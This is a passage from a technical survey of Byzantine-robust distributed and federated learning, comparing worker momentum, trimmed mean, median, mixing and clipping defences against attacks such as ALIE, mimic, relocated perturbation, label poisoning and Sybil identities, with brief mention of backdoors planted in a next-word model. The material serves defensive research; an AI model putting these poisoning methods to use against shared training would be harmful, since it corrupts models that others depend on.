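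*Giskard* (2026) instead computes a median for a group of n nodes by repeatedly narrowing an interval. At each step, the protocol counts how many values are at or below a test point, and f Byzantine nodes can change this count by at most f. For any n above 2f, the result lies between two honest values, apart from a small rounding error. With 12 attackers among 51 nodes, these are the 14th and 26th of the 39 honest values. Attackers can bias the result exactly as far as they can bias a server's median, but they can't use it to split the nodes if all nodes receive the same result.

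## Which defences reduce the damage, and at what cost?

Attackers can bias the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean by a limited multiple of the honest spread. Larger batches and worker momentum reduce that spread, so the same attack does less harm. Other defences mix the workers' vectors before aggregating them, use a different aggregation rule or keep records on each worker. Worker momentum has the strongest evidence and needs almost no extra computation, but it can't remove the spread caused by workers holding different kinds of data.

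### Less noise

Making each batch four times larger halves the honest spread, and so halves the largest bias a given share of attackers can cause, but it quadruples the computation per round. Reducing the bias to a tenth would take batches 100 times larger.

Worker momentum gets a similar effect from gradients that the workers have already computed. Each honest worker i sends a running average of its own gradients,

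$$m_{i,t} = \beta\, m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_{i,t}$$

where β is the momentum coefficient. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1−β)β^k in this average. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance for parameter j settles at

$$(1-\beta)^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^{2k}\,\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma_j^2$$

With β = 0.9, the variance is 0.053σ_j², so the standard deviation falls to 0.23σ_j. Batches would have to be 19 times as large to achieve the same reduction. The last column of the table gives the furthest that 12 attackers among 51 workers can move the trimmed mean, in units of the original σ_j.

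| β | Honest spread | Equivalent increase in batch size | Average age of the gradients, in rounds | Largest bias of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 19 | 9 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 199 | 99 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1,999 | 999 | 0.01 |

A consistent attack doesn't average out. The weights in the running average add up to 1, so if a worker shifts its gradient by 1.5σ_j in every round, its momentum is eventually off by 1.5σ_j too. The honest momentum values have a spread of only 0.23σ_j, so this puts the worker 6.5 standard deviations from their mean. Attackers can apply ALIE to the momentum vectors instead and hide again, but their shift then has to shrink along with the spread. In the earlier example with one parameter, β = 0.9 would reduce the excess loss from 1.30 to about 0.07.

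The workers have to apply momentum before the server aggregates their vectors. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the workers or the server apply it if the aggregation rule is linear, as plain averaging is. The median and the trimmed mean aren't linear. If the server applies momentum to their outputs, it averages vectors that already contain the bias, which reduces the noise but not the bias.

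### What momentum costs

Momentum takes no extra gradient computations, and each worker only has to store one more vector. The main cost is that the gradients are out of date. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, by Farhadkhani and colleagues, separates the two effects in its proof. Raising β brings the honest workers' vectors closer together, but moves their average further from the current gradient. Their theorem balances the two by setting β = √(1−24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L is the smoothness constant of the loss. The learning rate shrinks as the planned number of rounds T grows, so a longer run uses smaller steps and longer averages. The remaining squared gradient is then of order

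$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda_F^2(n-f)\right)}$$

where λ_F is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. This goes to zero as T grows, for any f below n/2, so there is no error floor. It doesn't contradict the lower bound for methods that ignore who sent what, because each running average contains the history of a single worker.

With few attackers, adding workers improves this bound for the trimmed mean but worsens it for the median. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that the median picks a middle value instead of averaging. This bound is for the worst case, though, and with normally distributed noise the median's error also shrinks as workers join.

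Momentum can even make things worse if the true gradient keeps changing direction. Suppose it reverses in every round, as it might when the learning rate is too high for a steep valley in the loss. With β = 0.9, averaging leaves only 5% of the gradient but 23% of the noise, so the noise is over four times as large relative to the gradient as it would be without momentum.

Momentum can also remove only so much noise, because it averages over the examples that a worker has. In the earlier experiment, 20 workers used batches of 32 from a set of 60,000 images. If each worker always drew from its own 3,000 images, the momentum vectors would approach the gradients over those 3,000 images, which still differ between workers by about a tenth of the original spread. By β = 0.98 this difference is as large as the remaining batch noise, so raising β much further gains little.

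### Momentum against ALIE

Several teams have tested worker momentum against ALIE, with broadly similar results:

- Karimireddy and colleagues added worker momentum to their CIFAR-10 tests, with batches of 32. It generally improved every rule they tested, including the median and the trimmed mean, and training was more stable with larger β.
- Farhadkhani and colleagues had five attackers among 15 workers on MNIST and five among 25 on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, ALIE damaged training under robust rules. With β = 0.99, the median and the trimmed mean reached accuracies similar to training without an attack.
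- El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran 736 configurations, five times each, with six defences against ALIE and inner product manipulation. They looked at the cases in which an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%. Worker momentum always raised it again, and recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of these cases.

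The last result comes from the broadest test and is the least favourable, with a recovery of less than 20% in up to two fifths of the cases. The 2020 preprint of the same work tested the median but not the trimmed mean.

El Mhamdi and colleagues say their method *increases* the variance, which is consistent with the table above because the two differ only in scale. Momentum often adds up past gradients without the factor 1−β, which Karimireddy and colleagues note is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 1−β. With β = 0.9, this makes the noise 2.3 times larger and a steady gradient ten times larger. The ratio of noise to gradient therefore falls to 0.23 of its original value, as it does when the factor is included.

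All three teams tested image classifiers whose workers had similar data. Momentum has a much harder time when the data differ.

### What remains when workers hold different data

Momentum moves each worker's vector towards the gradient over that worker's own data. If one phone holds mostly photographs of cats and another mostly photographs of cars, these gradients stay apart however long the phones average. Let ℓ_i be the loss on worker i's data and ℓ_H the average loss of the honest workers. The usual assumption is that

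$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla\ell_i(x)-\nabla\ell_H(x)\|^2 \le G^2$$

for every model x. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* assumes a similar bound. G measures the differences in the data, and larger batches don't affect it.

These differences leave an error floor that no algorithm can avoid, with a squared gradient of order (f/n)G². Keeping records doesn't help here, because the unusual honest values now come from the same workers each round. Suppose that 12 of 51 workers send unusual gradients in every round. The records would list the same 12 workers whether they were honest and had the only pictures of sevens, or were attackers trying to make the model classify every picture as a seven.

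In the mimic attack, the Byzantine workers copy the messages of one honest worker. They send no false values, so no test for unusual values can catch them, but they give that worker's data too much influence. Suppose that for some parameter 20 honest workers always send −1 and 19 always send +1. The honest mean is about −0.03. If 12 attackers copy a worker that sends +1, the median becomes +1 and the trimmed mean becomes 0.41 in every round.

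### The robustness coefficient κ

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the (f, κ)-robustness defined earlier, in which κ limits the squared error of the aggregate as a multiple of the honest variance. It also determines how much an aggregation rule adds to this error floor. If workers use all their data in each round, training reaches a point where

$$\|\nabla\ell_H\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\ell_H(x_0)-\ell^*)}{T}$$

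where ℓ* is the lowest possible loss. With small batches and worker momentum, the terms that contain σ also vanish as T grows, but a multiple of κG² remains. Momentum therefore deals with the noise, and κ determines how much harm the differences in the data can do.

Allouah and colleagues prove these coefficients:

| Rule | κ | 1 attacker among 51 | 12 attackers among 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6f(n−f)/(n−2f)² | 0.12 | 3.9 |
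| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n−f)²/(n−2f)² | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Krum (modified) | 6(n−f)/(n−2f) | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n−2f) | 0.02 | 0.44 |

When there are few attackers, the trimmed mean's κ shrinks in proportion to f, as the lower bound does, but the median's κ cannot. Suppose 25 honest workers send −1 and another 25 send +1. A single attacker that sends +1 moves the median to +1, one standard deviation from the honest mean of zero, so the median's κ must be at least 1.

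The proof for the trimmed mean pairs each false value that survives the trimming with a dropped honest value that is further from the honest mean. Such a value exists because the rule must have dropped one honest value above the false value and another below it. The total squared deviation of the surviving false values therefore can't exceed that of the dropped honest values. The factor of 6 comes from loose steps elsewhere in the proof. By the earlier calculation, attackers can't move the trimmed mean further than √(f/(n−2f)) honest standard deviations. The square of that limit equals the lower bound, so no rule is better than the trimmed mean by this measure.

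This is consistent with the result that, under a bound on the covariance matrix, the error of the trimmed mean can be √d times larger than that of filtering. That result uses σ_max², the variance in the noisiest direction, while the definition of κ uses the total variance σ². If the noise is equally strong in every direction, an error of √κ·σ equals √(κd)·σ_max, so the definition already allows for the factor of √d. A rule that avoids this factor doesn't get a smaller κ as a result, because κ has to cover the worst case, in which all the variance lies along a single direction and σ equals σ_max.

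### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Mixing brings the honest vectors closer together by averaging some of the vectors with one another before the server applies its usual rule. In bucketing, the server randomly divides the vectors into small groups called buckets and passes the average of each bucket to the aggregation rule. With two vectors per bucket, the variance of the honest averages halves. However, a single false vector can corrupt the average of its bucket. If 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine, they can corrupt 12 of 26 buckets, which raises their share of the rule's inputs from 24% to 46%. Larger buckets could give them a majority.

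Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no chance:

1. For each vector, the server sorts all n vectors by their distance from it.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of the n−f nearest ones, including itself.
3. It applies the median, trimmed mean or another rule to the n averages.

In the earlier table of seven workers, the five vectors nearest to any honest worker's vector are the five honest ones, including its own. After mixing, all five honest workers hold the honest mean of (1.0, −0.5), and either coordinate-wise rule returns that mean exactly.

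Mixing can't remove false vectors that are closer than the honest ones. Suppose there are 12 ALIE attackers among 51 workers, with many parameters and independent noise. The distances worked out earlier for Krum imply that if z is below 1, all 12 false vectors are among every worker's 39 nearest vectors and shift every average by 12z/39, or 0.31z standard deviations. If z is above 1, they drop out of the honest workers' averages. The attack can therefore bias the result by about 0.31σ_j, which is a useful but modest reduction from the ceilings without mixing of 0.39σ_j for the median and 0.51σ_j for the trimmed mean.

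Mixing can, however, worsen the formal guarantee. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing first gives it a coefficient of at most 8f(κ+1)/(n−f). With one attacker among 51 workers, this lowers the median's guaranteed coefficient from 4.2 to 0.83, but with 12 attackers it raises the coefficient from 8.3 to 23. For 51 workers, the median's guarantee improves only if there are four attackers or fewer. The trimmed mean's guarantee gets worse even with one. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean in practice.

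They tested this on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine (the same share as 12 among 51), and divided the digits very unevenly among the workers. All workers used momentum with β = 0.9, and the attackers used a tuned version of ALIE. The table gives the best percentage accuracy over 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | ALIE: alone | ALIE: bucketing | ALIE: mixing | Mimic: alone | Mimic: bucketing | Mimic: mixing |
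|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 68.7 | 55.9 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 94.4 | 97.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 55.9 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 39.8 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Krum | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

Momentum alone wasn't enough here, as ALIE still lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by over 20 percentage points and the median's by almost 30. The mimic attack harmed the median more than the trimmed mean, as in the example with 39 honest workers, and both kinds of mixing removed almost all of the harm.

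Bucketing made both coordinate-wise rules worse against ALIE, probably because four attackers can spoil four of the nine buckets when each bucket holds two vectors. A trimmed mean that drops four values from each end of nine returns the median, which would explain why the two rules had identical results. On CIFAR-10, with only two attackers among 17 workers, the median with bucketing stayed at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, even when the workers' data were fairly similar.

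Nearest-neighbour mixing did better, but its gain of only 2.9 points for the trimmed mean under ALIE could be chance, because individual runs varied by eight or nine points. The main evidence for mixing is that it helped consistently across attacks. When the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients, for example, the trimmed mean reached 27.5% alone and 84.8% after mixing. The exception was the geometric median, which did better under ALIE without mixing.

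Mixing takes time proportional to n²d, like Krum, so it is slower than the coordinate-wise rules. It also removes their protection against the hidden attack. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, 12 attackers among 51 workers can get a spike of almost 100 standard deviations past the distance test. Mixing then puts the spike into every average at 12/39 of its size, so all 51 vectors passed to the median are wrong by about 31 standard deviations in the same parameter. Without mixing, the median's error in that parameter would be less than half a standard deviation. Allouah and colleagues did not include this attack among the five they tested.

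### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced centred clipping in the same paper as their lower bound. It works like ClippedGossip, except that the server clips each vector's difference from a shared centre c, usually the aggregate of the previous round. It then adds the average of the clipped differences to the centre:

$$c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-c)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|v_i-c\|}\right)$$

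A single pass takes time proportional to nd, like a plain average. It never discards an honest worker completely, so rare data keep some influence. A false vector can move the result by at most τ/n in a round. Because the next round starts from the biased result, a steady attack can build up an error of about fτ/(n−f), or 0.31τ with 12 attackers among 51 workers. If τ equals the honest spread σ, the error is 0.31σ, about the same as after nearest-neighbour mixing.

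Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if at most a tenth of workers are attackers, centred clipping's expected squared error is at most 4000ερ² after enough passes, where ε is the share of attackers and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. At a tenth, this allows a root-mean-square error of 20ρ, so the bound is a poor guide to accuracy in practice, and they say they didn't try to optimise the constants. In their experiments with momentum, centred clipping did best against almost every attack, and under ALIE it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

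Other teams have had less success with centred clipping. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that β = 0.99 protected it from ALIE but made it far worse when attackers used wrong labels, though the method could do well with β = 0.9. They also object that the right radius depends on the honest variance, which the server doesn't know, but Karimireddy and colleagues report stable results for radii from 0.1 to 1,000.

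Attackers can also exploit the centre, because they can work out where it is. The server sends out its model in every round, so a worker that knows the learning rate can subtract one model from the next and recover the previous aggregate. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, use this in an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation. ALIE places its false vectors around the honest mean, where clipping may shorten them. The relocated attack instead starts from the previous aggregate and adds a perturbation at right angles, so that its vectors can escape clipping.

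Özfatura and colleagues report that the attack lowers the accuracy of centred clipping and other robust rules by up to 33%, and that centred clipping's earlier success against ALIE gave "a false sense of security". The attack also worked against the trimmed mean. It can't shift that rule's output further than the rule allows, so any advantage over older attacks must come from a better or steadier direction. They also propose a replacement for centred clipping that takes about the same time and withstands both the new attack and older ones. But they designed both the attack and the defence, so an independent attacker might do better.

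### Tracking workers over time

A server can also add up what each worker sends over many rounds and exclude workers whose totals drift away from the rest. Over T rounds, the noise in an honest worker's total is about σ√T, while a steady shift of z standard deviations in every parameter adds up to zσT. The shift becomes detectable once z is well above 1/√T. With a window of 100 rounds, attackers would have to keep z to about 0.1 to avoid detection, whereas the original ALIE experiments used 1 or 1.5.

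Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this kind of history in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their method converges to a local minimum, a stronger result than that of most theorems about momentum, which allow training to end at a saddle point. Karimireddy and colleagues criticise the method for assuming that the noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which rules out even normally distributed noise. They also criticise it for removing suspects either permanently, which is risky if one of them is honest, or until the end of a window, which makes the results depend on the window's length.

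Attackers can respond by staying just below the threshold, or by behaving honestly until the server clears its list. Permanent exclusion is riskier when workers' data differ, because an honest worker with unusual data drifts away from the rest as steadily as an attacker does. An advantage of worker momentum is that the server never has to decide which workers are attackers.

### Compressed messages and absent workers

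Sending a full vector in every round uses a lot of bandwidth, so workers often compress it, commonly by keeping a random tenth of the entries and setting the rest to zero. If each worker chooses its own entries, about nine workers in ten send zero for each parameter, so the coordinate-wise median is zero and training stops. With 51 workers and 12 values dropped from each end, the trimmed mean is almost always zero too. In their 2026 work on compression, Gupta and colleagues avoid this by coordinating the workers' choices, and they combine this coordination with worker momentum.

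*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) applies momentum twice, so each worker sends a running average of its running average. With β = 0.9, the second average reduces the noise from 0.23σ to 0.16σ but raises the average age of the gradients from nine rounds to 18. Ordinary momentum with β = 0.95 gives nearly the same noise and delay, so the second average alone has little advantage over a larger β.

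With partial participation, as when thousands of phones train a model together, the server picks only a few workers for each round, and attackers may be a majority of those. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random, at least half of the ten are Byzantine in about one round in 40. No aggregation rule can help in such a round, and the attackers can send values of any size. Workers' momentum also becomes outdated between the rounds they take part in. If a worker takes part in every tenth round and β = 0.9, the gradients in its momentum are about 90 rounds old on average.

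Otsuka and colleagues' delayed momentum aggregation addresses the first of these difficulties. The server stores the latest momentum vector from every worker and includes the stored vectors of absent workers in each aggregation, so the attackers' share stays at 20%. However, the stored vectors are out of date, and 100 of them take up about 400 gigabytes of memory for a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes per number.

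*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends worker momentum to Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and limits the size of every step. Even a very large false vector therefore can't make the model jump, but it can still turn the step in the wrong direction. For small steps, the paper's inequalities guarantee a lower loss only if the gradient is more than twice as large as the error in the aggregate, both measured by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). Attackers who keep the error small but steady can therefore stop progress near a good model, and the server still has to reduce the honest spread to limit them.

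## How serious is the threat in practice?

The threat depends mostly on what share of the workers an attacker can control. In a system that trains on a billion phones, controlling even 1% of them would be very expensive, and the trimmed mean loses almost no accuracy at the shares an attacker could plausibly afford. In a small project that anyone can join over the internet, an attacker may be able to cheaply control 20% to 48% of the workers, the range used in many laboratory experiments.

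### Laboratory shares and real ones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares the usual experiments with federated learning in production. In federated learning, data owners keep their data on their own machines and send only updates to a shared model. The owners may be people with phones, or up to about a hundred organisations such as banks and hospitals. The table shows how the phone version differs from earlier experiments on attacks that aim to lower accuracy.

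| | Earlier experiments | Phones in production |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in total | 50 to 100 | Thousands to ten billion |
| Workers in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Share under the attacker's control | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% or 0.1% |

The lower of the two production shares applies to *model poisoning*, where the attacker breaks into a device and can send any vector, as Byzantine workers can in the theory. The higher share applies to *data poisoning*, where the attacker only feeds false examples to an unmodified app.

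Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a device at about $25, so even 0.01% of the installations would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They argue that anyone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker could reach a much larger share, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

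These ceilings come from surveys and discussions among experts, including at a Google workshop, not from counts of compromised devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The argument about money also omits attackers with other motives, although the paper itself gives the example of a company that wants to make a competitor's product slightly worse.

### Accuracy at realistic shares

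Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 workers for handwritten characters (FEMNIST), 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for shopping records (Purchase). The server picked 25 or 50 of them at random each round. The attacks included ALIE, earlier attacks by Fang and colleagues and by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and a new one that trains the model to perform worse, then rescales the resulting update to do the most damage under the server's aggregation rule. In the data-poisoning attacks, the attackers changed labels.

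With plain averaging, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Model poisoning, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The evaluation section gives FEMNIST accuracy losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, whereas the first row gives two and ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust based on these results, but they also say that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% on FEMNIST would matter to a real service. By that standard, losses of nine or ten points are serious.

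The trimmed mean did much better. At realistic shares of compromised workers, no attack lowered its accuracy by more than one point on any dataset, and the same was true of Multi-Krum and *norm-bounding*. In norm-bounding, the server shortens every update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then averages, which takes little more computation than plain averaging. Even with 1% of workers compromised, most accuracy losses stayed below one point.

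The coordinate-wise median was tested only without an attack, and it reached 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging was more accurate than that even when one worker in a thousand sent updates computed from false labels. For an operator who expects only such weak attacks, using the median may lower accuracy more than the attacks would.

### Why the small bias doesn't build up

A bias that repeats for thousands of rounds could still matter, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of workers compromised. The strongest attacks had no effect on the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum and lowered accuracy by less than 5% under norm-bounding.

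By the earlier arithmetic, an attacker share of 0.1% has little effect on the trimmed mean. If the server picks 50 workers per round, about one round in 20 includes an attacker. If that attacker's value lies above the 49 honest ones and the server trims one value from each end, the trimmed mean shifts by about 0.047σ_j in that round. Averaged over all rounds, the shift is only 0.0023σ_j, about 1/220 of what 12 attackers among 51 workers can achieve. In the one-parameter model, the excess loss grows with the square of the bias, so it would be about 50,000 times smaller.

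In the experiment, the trimmed mean follows the paper's definition, so the server drops as many values from each end as there are compromised workers in that round. A real server would not have this number. In most rounds it is zero, which makes the rule identical to plain averaging. A real server would have to trim a fixed number, but at these shares of compromised workers a small one would be enough. If it dropped three values from each end of 50, the attackers would outnumber the values dropped from each end in less than one round in four million.

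### What the figures for plain averaging leave out

Plain averaging survives even though one unrestricted attacker can set the average to anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to random selection, which leaves most rounds without an attacker. But they measure the highest accuracy reached in any round, and they also say that the model learns nothing further once the server picks a single model-poisoning attacker.

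In the FEMNIST runs, the server picked 50 workers in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 25,000 picks. An attacker with 0.01% of the workers can expect to be picked 2.5 times, and has about an 8% chance of never being picked. The first pick would come after about 200 rounds on average. In most runs the final model would therefore be useless, and the reported accuracy would belong to a model from before the attack. The operator could restore a saved copy, but couldn't continue training until something stopped the attacker.

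Production systems may select as many as 5,000 workers per round. With that many workers and the same share of attackers, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker, and plain averaging would almost certainly fail within ten rounds. The study is therefore good evidence that simple defences are enough for phones, but it does little to show that operators can do without any.

It also covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. They cite an earlier attack on plain averaging that planted a backdoor in a next-word prediction model with over 90% success.

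### Banks and hospitals

Training among organisations is much more like laboratory experiments than training on phones is, because there are few workers and all of them take part in every round. One malicious organisation among 50 is 2% of the workers, which is 200 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for hacked phones.

They tested only data poisoning here, in which customers' false data reached the organisations' training sets, and found that it had no effect even with plain averaging. They rule out model poisoning by arguing that an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time, or an organisation would have to break its contract and risk criminal charges. That makes an attack unlikely, but a single successful one could ruin a model trained with plain averaging. The trimmed mean is an easy precaution against this. If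 the organisations' values follow a normal distribution, one attacker among 50 could shift the trimmed mean only about a ninth as far as ten could.

### When attackers can only change labels

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) make the best case for plain averaging in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They criticise the production study for its tiny attacker shares and lack of theory, and consider attackers who make up 10% or more of the workers but can only change labels. For example, someone who wants to spoil an organisation's spam filter might mark spam as legitimate mail, while their computer still follows the training protocol.

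A wrong label can do only limited damage to a gradient. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, the gradient of one example is at most twice as long as the example's input vector, whatever the label. Let ḡ_H be the mean honest gradient, ḡ_P the mean gradient of the poisoned workers, and ε their share. The error of the plain average is then exactly

$$\bar g - \bar g_H = \varepsilon\,(\bar g_P - \bar g_H)$$

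If no poisoned gradient is further than A from the honest mean, plain averaging has an error of at most εA. Peng and colleagues prove that training with worker momentum then leaves a squared gradient norm of order ε²A². For the trimmed mean, they give a bound of order ε²D²/(1−2ε)², where D is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. The trimmed mean's error comes from differences between the honest workers' data.

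A is about as large as D when each worker holds only one class. The two expressions then differ by a factor of 25 if 40% of the workers are poisoned, but by a factor of only about 1.6 if 10% are. The constants could easily outweigh the smaller factor, so the experiments are more informative than the theory when few workers are poisoned.

In the most detailed of these, ten workers trained a small network on handwritten digits, and one of them, the attacker, changed labels from y to 9−y. Peng and colleagues varied how unevenly the digits were spread among the workers and how many labels the attacker changed. The table gives accuracies in percent when the attacker changed none of its labels and when it changed all of them. LFighter, a defence designed for wrong labels, groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

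| Spread of the digits (lower is more uneven) | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.4 → 94.2 | 94.3 → 93.7 | 94.2 → 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 → 83.3 | 91.3 → 80.5 | 91.7 → 94.5 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 → 83.1 | 85.2 → 75.1 | 85.2 → 94.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.6 → 85.1 | 80.1 → 72.6 | 86.8 → 81.6 |

Plain averaging beat the trimmed mean in all 36 combinations that Peng and colleagues tested, although some of the differences were tiny. But averaging didn't withstand the attack any better. With the most uneven data, the attack lowered averaging's accuracy by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5. The trimmed mean was still less accurate because it had already lost 14.5 points without any false labels, presumably by trimming away information from the workers with unusual digits.

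The paper's title is also too broad. LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points in the two middle rows, and averaging was clearly worse than the robust rules in a separate test with softmax regression and evenly spread data.

### The same result on networks

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to networks without a server. If the averaging weights give every node the same total influence, a poisoned node's gradient has weight 1/n in the network-wide average wherever the node is, and the error is again of order ε²A².

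The threat to robust rules depends on the largest poisoned share in any honest node's neighbourhood, counting the node itself. One test network is a fan of ten nodes, with nine honest nodes in a line and a poisoned node linked to all of them. The poisoned share is a tenth overall but a third at the ends of the line. The error terms depend on the squares of these shares, so the local share gives a term about 11 times larger than the overall share does. In a second network, the shares are a tenth overall and a ninth locally, so the factor is only 1.2.

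In a third network, the poisoned node is the only connection between two groups of honest nodes, so a robust rule that rejects its model also cuts off information from the other group. Averaging keeps this information, and it was the most accurate method on this network when each node held different classes. It also did best on the fan with such data, but robust rules such as IOS did better on the fan when all nodes held similar data.

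All of this holds only if the poisoned nodes follow the protocol. Guo and colleagues showed that a node that can send any model can take control of a network that uses plain averaging.

### Limiting what a worker can send

Norm-bounding makes it much safer to assume that damage is limited, because the bound applies to any attacker. If no vector can be longer than τ, then no vector's distance from the honest mean can exceed τ plus the length of that mean. If τ equals the honest spread σ and the true gradient is close to zero, 12 attackers among 51 workers can cause an error of at most about 0.27σ in the average, compared with about 0.51σ for the trimmed mean. This fits the ALIE tests, in which plain averaging did better than the robust rules.

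But norm-bounding offers little protection against a spike in one parameter. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, the same attackers could shift a single parameter by over 23 standard deviations, while the trimmed mean would limit the shift to about half a standard deviation. If attackers made up only 0.01% of participants, the average shift per round would be about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so this weakness matters much more in a small group than among millions of phones.

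Limiting how much data each worker may use works similarly against attackers who can't modify the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false examples do more damage when a worker can submit more of them, so they recommend such a limit.

### Open training

The reassuring results assume that identities are hard to fake. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems prevent this, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. (They cite a report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019.)

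An open project on the internet may have no such protection. If there are h honest workers, an attacker needs

$$f = \frac{\varepsilon h}{1-\varepsilon}$$

identities to reach a share of ε. With 40 honest workers, ten identities give the attacker 20% and 27 give it 40%. These are ordinary laboratory shares, and at $25 per device they would cost $250 and $675.

Training a large language model needs far more expensive hardware, which also tends to keep the number of honest workers small. But the hardware requirement makes an attack expensive only if the server checks that each worker has done its share of the computation. Otherwise an attacker could compute one gradient, turn it into a false vector and send slightly different copies under all the names it controls. An attacker who keeps returning under new names would also remove the advantage of worker momentum.

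It is hard to say how much damage such an attack would do to a large language model. Gboard predicts words, but Shejwalkar and colleagues used images and shopping records because data from real deployments is private. Peng and colleagues trained only image classifiers. These results may not carry over to language models, since Karimireddy and colleagues expect gradient noise in language tasks to be further from a normal distribution.

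### Unlucky rounds

Random selection protects a system when attackers are rare, but when they are common it can give them a majority in some rounds, which is the problem that Otsuka and colleagues address. The table shows how often attackers would make up at least half of a round if the server picked from a very large population:

| Attackers' share of all workers | 10 workers per round | 50 workers per round |
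|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 round in 16,000 | Practically never |
| 20% | 1 round in 30 | 1 round in 480,000 |
| 30% | 1 round in 7 | 1 round in 420 |

A single such round can be enough to ruin the model, so the risk over a whole training run is much higher than the risk in any one round. With 30% attackers and 50 workers per round, the chance of at least one such round during 1,000 rounds of training is about 91%.

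The trimmed mean can fail even when far fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. If 20% of all workers are Byzantine and the server picks 50 at random each round, it will pick ten attackers on average, but more than ten in about 42% of rounds. In those rounds, if the server drops only ten values from each end, at least one false value of any size can enter the average. Dropping 15 from each end reduces the share of vulnerable rounds to 3%. Dropping 20 reduces it to about one in 3,000, but leaves only ten of the 50 values to average.
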